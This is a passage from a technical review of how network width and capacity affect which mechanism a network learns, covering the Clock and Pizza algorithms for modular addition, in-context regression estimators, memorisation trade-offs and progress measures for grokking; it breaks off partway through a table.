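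A network can also fail to learn features even when the scaling allows them to change. Montanari and Wang use 1/*N* scaling and find a sharp threshold in the number of examples per input dimension. They divide the directions the network must learn into easy and hard ones. For example, if the correct output depends symmetrically on two components of the input, their sum is easy to find and their difference is hard. The network learns the easy directions in a few steps of gradient descent, but its weights remain almost at right angles to the hard ones. It can learn the hard directions later only if the loss surface has developed a downward slope towards them, which requires enough data.

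In the earlier example of a single neuron, the threshold was about 6 examples per dimension, 12 times as many as the best known algorithm needs. With 17.5 examples per dimension, the neuron first overfitted and then generalised. The threshold depends on the network's width, activation function, loss and initial weights, so width can affect which features a network learns even when its output is scaled so that the features keep changing during training.

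In other cases, the amount of data limits what a network learns, and extra width goes unused. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) calculates how many features a network can learn when some contribute much more to the output than others. If the contributions fall off as a power law with exponent β, a network with one hidden layer learns a number of features proportional to (*n*/*d*)<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. Width is the limit only in networks too narrow to learn that many. At β = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of features. With two hidden layers, the network learns nothing until the number of examples is of the order of *d*². It then learns the first layer and many features of the second in a single jump, because neither layer is useful without the other. The two-layer result is based on a heuristic formula,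 which simulations support.

The scaling objection also affects how to read the experiments on memorising and generalising in the previous section. Under common parametrisations, wider networks are lazier, which should make them need more data. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, so laziness can't explain their result and may have hidden part of the benefit of width. Laziness could explain why Zhu and colleagues, who multiplied the initial weights by 10, found that wider language models needed more data. These inferences are rough because the two-layer estimates may not apply to transformers, which both groups trained. A cleaner test would train networks at each width under both standard and maximal-update parametrisation, with the same data and enough time to finish. A crossover at the same width under both would be much better evidence for an effect of capacity than any of the experiments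 that used only one.

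## Two algorithms for modular addition and the width at which they trade places

Clock and Pizza, the two methods for addition modulo 59 in the opening example, are both correct on every input. They therefore provide a more direct test than memorising and generalising do of whether capacity can change a network's mechanism without changing its accuracy.

### How Clock and Pizza add

Both methods place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, with the number *a* at (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours when *k* = 1 and 17 places apart when *k* = 17, but every number has its own place in both cases.

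Clock adds the two angles. The network multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products using the angle-addition formulas, such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*. This gives the point for *a* + *b*. The network then compares that point with the position of each possible answer *c*, so the logit for *c* is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. The hard part is the multiplication. Attention can do it, because it multiplies the signal from one input by a weight that itself depends on the inputs.

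Pizza doesn't need to multiply its inputs. The network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the difference between the two numbers determines where on the line the midpoint falls. The line's angle is only half the angle of the sum, and the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and doesn't change when the midpoint moves to the opposite side. The logit for *c* is then approximately

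|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, and a simple version of Pizza needs only eight units per circle. It roughly approximates cos 2*t* with |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|. At *t* = 22.5°, this gives 0.54, while the true value is 0.71. Trained networks approximate it more closely by combining more units. Zhong and colleagues found that one Pizza network without attention used 44 hidden units for a single circle.

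He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how so many units can work together. They trained networks with a layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23. As in Pizza, the networks added the two inputs before that layer. Units with the same frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle, so their individual errors largely cancelled. This even spread appeared only in networks with enough hidden units, which is one reason to expect extra width to help Pizza.

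### Nearly opposite inputs

Pizza works poorly when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

For 0 + 29 on a circle with *k* = 1, the two points are about 177° apart, and their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1, which is 0.0057 above the logits of 28 and 30. Pizza gives it a logit of 0.027, with a lead of 0.00015. That lead would be enough if the network computed the formula exactly, but small errors can easily erase it.

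A second circle with *k* = 2 solves the problem for this pair. On that circle, 0 and 29 are only about 6° apart, so their midpoint is close to the edge. Adding the logits from both circles puts 29 about 0.023 above the next-highest answers, 150 times its margin with one circle.

Zhong and colleagues saw the same weakness in a trained Pizza network when they removed all but one circle from its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. Overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at certain differences between the two inputs, as the formula predicts. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

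### Two measurements that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*, averaged over 100 random combinations of two inputs and a possible answer. An exact Pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are the same and the value is 1. For an exact Clock with one circle, the similarity is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

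Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. To calculate it, Zhong and colleagues group the input pairs by their difference, find the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit within each group, and average the results. They divide this average by the standard deviation over all pairs.

| Reference network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
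|---|---|---|
| Pizza (constant attention) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Clock (normal attention) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance would be 0 for an exact Pizza and undefined for an exact Clock, which gives every right answer the same logit and so makes both standard deviations zero. A high value for a Clock network therefore reflects imperfections that depend little on the difference between the inputs. The gradient symmetricity of 33.36% also suggests that the reference Clock network is not an exact Clock.

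Zhong and colleagues consider a distance irrelevance below 0.4 typical of Pizza and a higher one typical of Clock. If distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity disagree, they use low distance irrelevance to identify Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. High distance irrelevance is not enough to identify Clock, because it also appeared in some networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what method these networks used.

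On each of the three main circles in the reference Pizza network, the Pizza formula for the logits explained about 99% of their variation, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas have so much in common that Clock's would explain about 80% of the variation in exact Pizza logits, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that the network partly used Clock.

### The boundary between Clock and Pizza

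To find out when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate between 0 and 1. At rate 1, a transformer has normal attention. At rate 0, every attention weight is fixed at 1, so attention can't multiply one input by another. In between, each weight is a weighted average of its normal value and 1.

They trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512 and attention rates from 0 to 1, both chosen at random. Each network trained on 80% of the table for 20,000 passes, with the same learning rate and weight decay at every width. They kept only the networks that reached 100% validation accuracy, and their main analysis included only those that also had circular embeddings.

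At a fixed width of 128, low attention rates produced Pizza and high rates produced Clock. When width also varied, the attention rate at which networks switched from Pizza to Clock rose almost linearly with width. A wider network can therefore use Pizza at an attention rate where a narrower one uses Clock. The result was similar with a different activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input.

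The boundary probably did not reach the ordinary transformer, which has an attention rate of 1, at any width up to 512. The Pizza network in the opening example had normal attention and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, but Zhong and colleagues chose its width of 1,024 by extrapolating the boundary. They needed several tries to get this network, so it is not evidence that most ordinary transformers of that width learn Pizza. The evidence for a crossover capacity therefore comes almost entirely from transformers with weakened attention.

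The change is also less sharp than a single boundary line suggests. Zhong and colleagues drew the line by logistic regression, after sorting networks by whether their gradient symmetricity was above 98% and their distance irrelevance below 0.6. They think some networks near the boundary are hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. If so, the crossover capacity is the width at which one method becomes more common or stronger, though the other may remain.

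Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. They may use algorithms other than Clock and Pizza, but Zhong and colleagues did not work these out in detail. Their test for circularity was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used an impure form of Clock or Pizza. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates, where circular networks usually use Pizza.

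### Whether efficiency explains the boundary

Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary by the relative strength of a transformer's attention and linear layers. Strong attention favours Clock because attention can multiply. Greater width favours Pizza because it makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. In their transformers, the number of hidden units rises from 128 at width 32 to 2,048 at width 512, but the number of attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, stays at four. One could test the explanation by adding heads as the network gets wider, which should make the boundary rise less steeply if the explanation is right.

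This explanation is about what each part of the network can do. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether Clock and Pizza differ in efficiency. They did not compare the parameter norms the two algorithms need to produce the same logits, or measure how those norms change with width.

Efficiency could explain the effect of the attention rate. A rate of 0.5 halves the part of attention that depends on the inputs, so Clock needs larger weights elsewhere to compute the same product. Weight decay would then favour Pizza. The effect of width is harder to predict because extra width may reduce the weight norm that either algorithm needs, as with memorising and generalising.

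Training time might also contribute. The Pizza-like pattern that faded in one network during training might last longer in wider networks, so some networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as Pizza after 20,000 passes might have become Clock with more training. The learning rate is another possible cause, since keeping it constant as width grows can change how much the features move. The experiment is good evidence that width can affect which method a network has at the end of training, but much weaker evidence for premise 3, which attributes the switch to costs or learning speeds that change at different rates.

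### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues base their case for a single abstract algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, on what they call a simple neuron, a hidden unit whose input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. They found that this description fit most first-layer units well in transformers with and without normal attention and in networks with no attention layer.

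Such a unit responds to a group of numbers, called an approximate coset, that lie close together on its circle. For example, with modulus 59 and frequency 17, the number 7 is next to 0 on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. A unit centred on 0 responds most strongly to 0, then to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45. Units with other frequencies group the numbers differently.

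A network needs few frequencies to single out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues model each frequency as a wave that adds at most 1 to a logit, and prove a bound on how many random frequencies give the right answer a clear lead. For modulus 59, the bound implies that 4 frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead of more than 0.4. For modulus 3,481, the square of 59, only 7 are needed for an even chance of a similar lead per frequency. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

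McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is the Clock formula, which lacks the factor that makes Pizza weak on nearly opposite inputs. Their abstract algorithm covers both methods partly because it leaves out this distinguishing factor. They place this common solution at the most abstract of neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which concerns what problem a system solves. Marr treats how the system solves the problem as a separate question, and Clock and Pizza could still differ in how they solve it.

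Width also affects how well the common description fits. McCracken and colleagues found that some units in narrow networks respond to a second frequency as well as their main one, and that this happens less often in wider networks. Simple neurons may therefore be common in wide networks, but training does not guarantee them, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a single neuron trained on modular addition doesn't always end up with a single frequency.

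### Whether trained networks use Clock at all

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that transformers with normal and constant attention use nearly the same internal representations, and that Clock does not arise in practice.

They examined the shape formed by the inputs to a group of hidden units with the same frequency, with one point for each pair of numbers. Clock should produce a circle, because all pairs with the same sum end up at the same point. Pizza should produce a filled disc, because midpoints can fall at any distance from the centre. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and both produced a disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each. A network that received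 the embeddings side by side instead produced a torus, the surface of a ring.

They also trained hundreds of networks of each type and recorded which input pair each hidden unit responded to most strongly. In transformers with attention rates of 0 and 1, the two numbers in that pair were usually equal or nearly equal. The distributions of pairs for these two types of transformer differed by only 0.034, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Both differed from the side-by-side networks by about 0.17 to 0.20.

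They support this with a proof that, under certain conditions on the waves' starting points, simple neurons can produce only a disc or a torus. The proof can't rule out Clock by itself, because it assumes that each unit adds a separate wave for each input, whereas a Clock unit would respond to a wave in *a* + *b*. The case against Clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons describe real networks. The fit is good but not perfect, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few units in transformers with normal attention respond to *a* + *b*. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak source of multiplication. The finding also fits the idea that some networks are hybrids, with much more Pizza than Clock.

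Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the older measurements, and the results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the networks are nearly the same. Over all possible combinations of inputs and answers, the distributions of gradient symmetricity at rates 0 and 1 differed by 0.775, while those of distance irrelevance differed by about 0.21. Neither measurement always separated the two types, and networks with normal attention covered a wide range of values. They conclude that the measurements mostly detect whether hidden units respond to both inputs with matching waves. On that view, a network can have a higher distance irrelevance because its frequencies complement each other well, without using Clock.

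That could be right, but it wouldn't explain the systematic difference in gradient symmetricity. The inputs to the hidden units might form similar shapes while the final logits respond differently to small changes in the embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested only rates 0 and 1 and did not vary the width systematically, so their results don't show what happens at the boundary.

Later papers still use the older terms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) calls the standard transformer's method Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats Clock and Pizza as different solutions, though it credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

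### At what level a switch counts

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two explanations of how a network works as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They argue that this definition works only after choosing a level of abstraction, and that ignoring the level leads to absurd results.

Sun and Toneva's experiments suggest that similarity between algorithms comes in degrees. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They then made 100 variants of each and scored how hard it was to tell different methods apart using the networks' internal representations, where a score near 1 means the representations don't distinguish them. Pairs of different sorting methods averaged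 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting method averaged 0.01. Two sorting methods are therefore different algorithms at a fine level of detail and versions of the same one at a coarser level. They did not test modular addition, but the Clock and Pizza algorithms may be related in a similar way.

The claim about capacity concerns circuits, so the finer level is the relevant one. The networks on either side of Zhong and colleagues' boundary also behave differently, since Pizza networks' logits are weakest on predictable pairs of inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about whether one circuit replaces another or a single kind of circuit gradually changes. Repeating their measurements on networks of different widths, at a fixed attention rate near the boundary, would help decide between these possibilities.

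## In-context regression: a different estimator at each model size

Clock and Pizza give the same answers, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining logits or internal structure. Transformers that solve regression problems are easier to classify because the candidate methods make different predictions. The method that a network matches best changes with its size.

### The task and three estimators

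In-context learning is a trained network's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models can do this, but linear regression is a simpler setting for studying it. The network receives several pairs (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>), where each *y*<sub>i</sub> is the dot product of *x*<sub>i</sub> with a hidden weight vector *w*. It then has to predict the output for a new input. Each sequence has a different *w*, so the network has to estimate it from the pairs.

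Statisticians have several standard ways to make this estimate:

- One-step gradient descent starts from *w* = 0 and takes a single step that reduces the squared error on the examples. The estimate is 2*s* Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, where *s* is the step size.
- Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of *w*, which pulls the estimate towards zero.
- Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error alone. If many weight vectors fit the examples exactly, it conventionally takes the shortest one.

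Suppose the hidden weights are (1, 1), and the examples are (2, 0) with output 2 and (0, 1) with output 1. The right prediction for a new input of (1, 1) is 2.

| Estimator | Estimated weights | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, *s* = 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.3 |
| Ordinary least squares | (1, 1) | 2.0 |

The gradient step changes the estimate of the first weight more because the first example had a larger input. A single step always makes the first estimate four times the second, so no step size gets both weights right. Taking more steps helps. The prediction is about 1.32 after two steps, 1.59 after four, 1.83 after eight and 1.97 after 16.

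### Phases by depth and width

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers and widths from 16 to 1,024 on sequences of 40 input-output pairs. On eight-dimensional problems, their best network had 16 layers and a width of 512. Its predictions nearly matched those of least squares for almost any number of examples, with a squared difference below 0.01. When they added noise to the outputs, the predictions instead matched those of ridge regression with the λ that minimises the expected error.

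On problems without noise, the estimator that best matched the network's predictions changed with depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although it was still a poor approximation to their predictions. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers to least squares. The comparison used the best width, number of attention heads and learning rate at each depth.

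Width had a similar effect. Networks began to behave like ridge regression at a width of about 16 on eight-dimensional problems and about 32 on 16-dimensional ones. Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the smallest networks that were closer to least squares than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1, on problems with one to 20 dimensions. The required depth and width changed in steps with the dimension, but one attention head was always enough.

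### What matching predictions can establish

Akyürek and colleagues measured how close a network was to an estimator by giving both the same examples and averaging the squared difference between their predictions. They also fitted a linear function to the network's predictions and compared its weights with the estimator's. They found the phases by averaging the prediction differences over cases with fewer examples than input dimensions, where many weight vectors fit the examples.

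Both measurements use only the network's outputs. A network could produce least-squares predictions with a closed formula, by updating its estimate after each example, or with many gradient steps. Labelling each network by its nearest estimator can also make a gradual change look like distinct phases. In the example above, repeated gradient descent starts at 1.0, passes close to the ridge prediction after two steps and then approaches the least-squares prediction. If every network used gradient descent and deeper ones took more steps, the same three phases could appear without any change of algorithm.

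Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small models that try to recover a quantity from a trained network's internal activity. On four-dimensional problems, the probes could recover the sum of *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. They did much worse on a network trained with the same hidden weights in every sequence, which could make predictions without learning from the examples. This is decent evidence that the first network computes something like a weight estimate. But a probe can recover information that the network does not use, and many regression algorithms would compute both quantities. The experiment also doesn't compare networks from different phases.

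The network's predictions closely matched those of least squares, which are a linear function of the new input. But when the network was given few examples, its predictions were not purely linear.

### Inability or competition

Competition between estimators can explain why a small network uses the worse one only if the network is also able to compute the better one. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can take one gradient step on one example with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to the input dimension *d*. Their construction for updating a ridge estimate with one example needs a width proportional to *d*². In both constructions, processing more examples takes proportionally more layers.

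These constructions show only that a given size is sufficient. The ridge construction uses 3*d*² + 5*d* + 3 units before counting working space, which is 235 units for eight dimensions and 851 for 16, but trained networks behaved like ridge regression with only 16 and 32 units, respectively. The theorems therefore don't rule out a small network computing a better estimator.

The effect of depth is clearer in a simplified transformer. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed networks with linear attention, no feed-forward layers and the same weights in every layer. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, training makes a network with *L* layers act as *L* steps of gradient descent with the best fixed step size. A one-layer network of this kind can take only one step, so it can't implement a better estimator.

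Their formula also gives the prediction error at each depth. With as many examples as input dimensions and no noise, it works out as follows:

| Layers | Share of the output's variance left as error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 14% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

The paper's stated result for one layer would give 25%, but its general formula gives 50%. The error falls steadily with depth, with no sudden change between phases. With very long contexts, one layer removes the error, but the estimators also agree with each other in that case.

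The phases in ordinary transformers must also show up as changes in error, because of how Akyürek and colleagues measured them. With normally distributed hidden weights and no noise, shortest-vector least squares has the lowest possible expected squared error, and any other predictor's error is higher by exactly its average squared difference from least squares. A network that moves closer to least squares therefore, on average, also makes smaller errors on new problems.

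This counts against treating the phases as evidence of competition between equally accurate circuits. In modular addition both circuits can fit the training data, but here a better estimator directly reduces the training loss, and the best networks were trained without weight decay. The simplest explanation is that each network uses the best estimator it can compute, or the best that training can find. A hand-built two-layer transformer that computed least squares accurately would show that such networks aren't limited by what they can compute, but nobody seems to have built one.

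### When a network can memorise the tasks

Two solutions can compete if the hidden weight vectors come from a fixed list during training. The network can memorise the list and average the stored vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples. It can also use ridge regression, which works on new weight vectors too. Memorising gives a lower loss than ridge regression on the training tasks but a higher loss on new tasks.

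Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this contest in regression, classification and a task in which the network infers the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. The networks memorised the tasks when there were few and generalised when there were many. At intermediate numbers, such as 64 tasks in regression, they generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of grokking.

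They explain the reversal as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their model treats a network's prediction as a mixture of the memorising and generalising predictions. The logarithm of the ratio of the memorising share to the generalising share is

*gN*<sup>1−*a*</sup> Δ*L* − log 2 · (*K*<sub>M</sub><sup>*b*</sup> − *K*<sub>G</sub><sup>*b*</sup>).

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing a program for each together with any data it stores. The constants *a*, *b* and *g* are fitted to the network's predictions.

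Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with training and eventually outweighs it, so the network switches to memorising. Adding tasks makes the list longer, which raises *K*<sub>M</sub>, and brings ridge regression's loss closer to the memorising predictor's, which lowers Δ*L*. Both changes delay the switch. To look for it in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted.

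The formula predicted the networks' outputs well with only three fitted constants, including for combinations of training time and task number left out of the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. That supports the general form of the trade-off, but compressed program length is a crude measure of how hard a program is for a transformer to implement, since a short program may be harder than a long one.

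### What happens when these networks get wider

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layers from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks kept memorising at larger numbers of tasks, and the fitted exponent *b* fell as width increased.

Lowering *b* reduces both complexity penalties, but the larger one more. If the memorising predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one 1,000, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the memorising penalty from 100 to 40 and the generalising penalty from 32 to 16, before the factor of log 2. The gap shrinks from about 68 to 24. If *a* is 0.5 and the other constants stay the same, the switch to memorising then happens after about an eighth as much training.

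This has the form of premise 3, because the penalties on the two predictors change at different rates as capacity grows. But Wurgaft and colleagues did not measure those penalties independently. They gave both predictors the same exponent, *b*, so any fall in it has to help the more complex one, and they estimated *b* from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The narrowest network may also be partly limited by what it can compute. It has to compare the examples with every stored task, and 32 feed-forward units may be too few to do that accurately. Storage is unlikely to be the limit. Storing 64 regression tasks in eight dimensions takes 512 numbers, or about 5,200 parameters at 8 bits per number and the storage rate that Song and Ye measured, and even one layer of this network has about 20,000 parameters.

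The effect is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in modular addition, where wider networks generalised from less data. The likely reason is that in these experiments, unlike in modular addition, memorising can reach a lower training loss than generalising, so training favours memorising in networks that can do it more easily.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that competition, rather than inability, can decide the outcome. The task uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A network can retrieve the best-matching chains from training or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. Each approach can use the frequencies of either single states or transitions between states, which makes four algorithms. Bigram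 inference, which infers the probabilities from transitions in the sequence, works best on new chains.

When Park and colleagues made a two-layer transformer four times wider, the number of training chains needed for bigram inference to appear rose 16-fold, to 1,024. The wider network can still use this algorithm, since it can reproduce the narrower network. They conclude that the wider network learns to retrieve stored chains faster relative to learning bigram inference, which prevents bigram inference from taking over.

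Park and colleagues held total computation constant, so the wider network trained on fewer sequences. If its parameter count rose about 16-fold, it trained for roughly 7,000 steps instead of 108,000. Bigram inference appeared in one of the narrower networks after only about 600 steps, so the shorter training run probably doesn't explain the result. But the comparison covers only two widths, and they note that it conflicts with an earlier finding by Kirsch and colleagues that widening a network helps it learn new tasks in context.

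These strategies can cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network can solve from stored knowledge or from its context. The network ends up combining the two, and one strategy can help another develop even if it later replaces the one it helped. A model in which circuits can only take output from each other would leave out this cooperation.

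Park and colleagues also found switches between algorithms during training that barely showed in the training loss. In a network trained on 128 chains, the loss on those chains fell smoothly while the mixture of algorithms changed. The loss on new chains, however, dropped sharply when bigram inference appeared.

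## Why loss and accuracy can miss a switch, and progress measures that detect it

At least one of the switches that Park and colleagues found was visible in the loss on new chains. Premise 4 concerns switches that are harder to detect because loss and accuracy hardly change on training or held-out data. This can happen when both mechanisms are equally accurate, when the task is a small part of what the network does, when researchers average over several runs, or when a network has both mechanisms and slowly changes how much it relies on each.

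### How a switch can go unnoticed

Clock and Pizza are equally accurate mechanisms, and a switch from one to the other may change the loss, but perhaps by too little for anyone to notice. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they replaced its logits with the closest combination of the waves in the Clock formula, the loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This fivefold improvement corresponds to a rise in the probability of the right answer from about 0.99999976 to 0.99999995.

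In a network that performs many tasks, one task may hardly affect the total loss. Suppose a task accounts for 1/1,000 of the loss, and a new mechanism reduces the task's loss by 10%. The total then falls by 0.01%, for example from 2.0000 to 1.9998. If the total varied by 0.1% between random seeds, a researcher would need about 800 runs at each of two widths to make the difference twice its standard error. If the researcher measured the task's loss separately, 8 runs at each width would be enough, even if that loss varied by 10% between seeds.

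Averages over seeds can also mislead. Suppose that over five increasing widths, the share of runs that use the second mechanism goes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the first mechanism scores 0% on some test and the second scores 100%, the average score rises smoothly, although each network scores either 0% or 100%. A researcher who trained one network per width would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 100%, which could fall between any two neighbouring widths, and a 41% chance of seeing the scores go up and down. If the two mechanisms are equally accurate, neither the average nor the individual scores change.

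Finally, the mixture of mechanisms within a network can drift. In the two-circuit simulation of Varma and colleagues, with 113 possible answers and a total output of 9, the losses can be worked out for any mixture:

| Generalising output | Memorising output | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.014 | 7.04 | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.014 | 1.75 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.75 | 100% |
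| 8 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 100% |

The training loss doesn't change, and the test accuracy changes only once. If both circuits also gave the right answer on test questions, the test loss would be 0.014 in every row and no ordinary measurement would reveal the switch.

Grokking resembles the table as it stands, with a jump in test accuracy, so it shows only that training loss can miss a switch.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

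Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provide the best evidence on what averages hide. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the accuracies formed two clusters, one for networks that could add the longer numbers and one for networks that mostly couldn't. The share of successful networks and the mean accuracy rose gradually with size, while the most common accuracy jumped.

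Accuracy can jump like this without any switch, because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If errors are independent and each of 40 digits is right 90% of the time, the network scores 1.5%. At 99% per-digit accuracy, it scores 67%. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues took the largest loss on any one symbol in each answer and averaged it over the questions. This score has no threshold, but the networks still formed two clusters.

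Successful runs first appeared at a depth of three layers, or at a width of 128 in six-layer networks. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only in larger networks. A study with one run per size would probably have reported a higher minimum.

The gap between the two sizes helps distinguish inability from competition. If some networks of a given size use a mechanism, networks of that size can implement it, so inability can't explain why the others don't. But this doesn't show that the resources either mechanism needs change with size, because larger networks might be more likely to start with useful weights, as Edelman and colleagues suggested for sparse parity.

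In another task, networks had to count from one number to another. With 250 seeds per size, mean accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful networks kept improving as width increased, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of networks succeeded. One-layer networks of every width counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at twice the length. Ordinary held-out accuracy did not reveal this failure.

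The closest case to a silent switch comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained transformers to turn English statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one gives the right question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary works. All the training questions and ordinary test questions were of the first kind, so a network that followed either rule would score about 100% on the ordinary test. On sentences of the second kind, a network that moved the main auxiliary would score 100%, and one that moved the first auxiliary would score 0%.

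On those sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 30% of the six-layer networks had learned the wrong rule, their average would also have been 70%, and a plot of averages would have shown no effect of depth.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. In each of 80 runs, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Across runs, the training losses formed a single smooth peak, but the losses on new multiple-choice questions formed clusters. The runs shared most of their starting weights, and the worst networks often failed because they did not answer in the required format. This is good evidence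 that the total loss can hide large differences on one task, but it doesn't identify two competing algorithms.

### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a network's internals to track the strength of one mechanism. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to research on sparse parity. Nanda and colleagues developed it into a method. They worked out the finished network's algorithm, then measured how much of that algorithm was present earlier in training.

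They used a Fourier transform to write the logits for addition modulo 113 as a sum of waves in the two inputs. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the finished network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They then defined two losses:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It is low when the generalising circuit can do the task by itself.
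- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies and keeping the rest. It is low when the network can produce its training answers without the generalising circuit, presumably by memorising.

Together these losses revealed the three phases of grokking:

| Passes through the data | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
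| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
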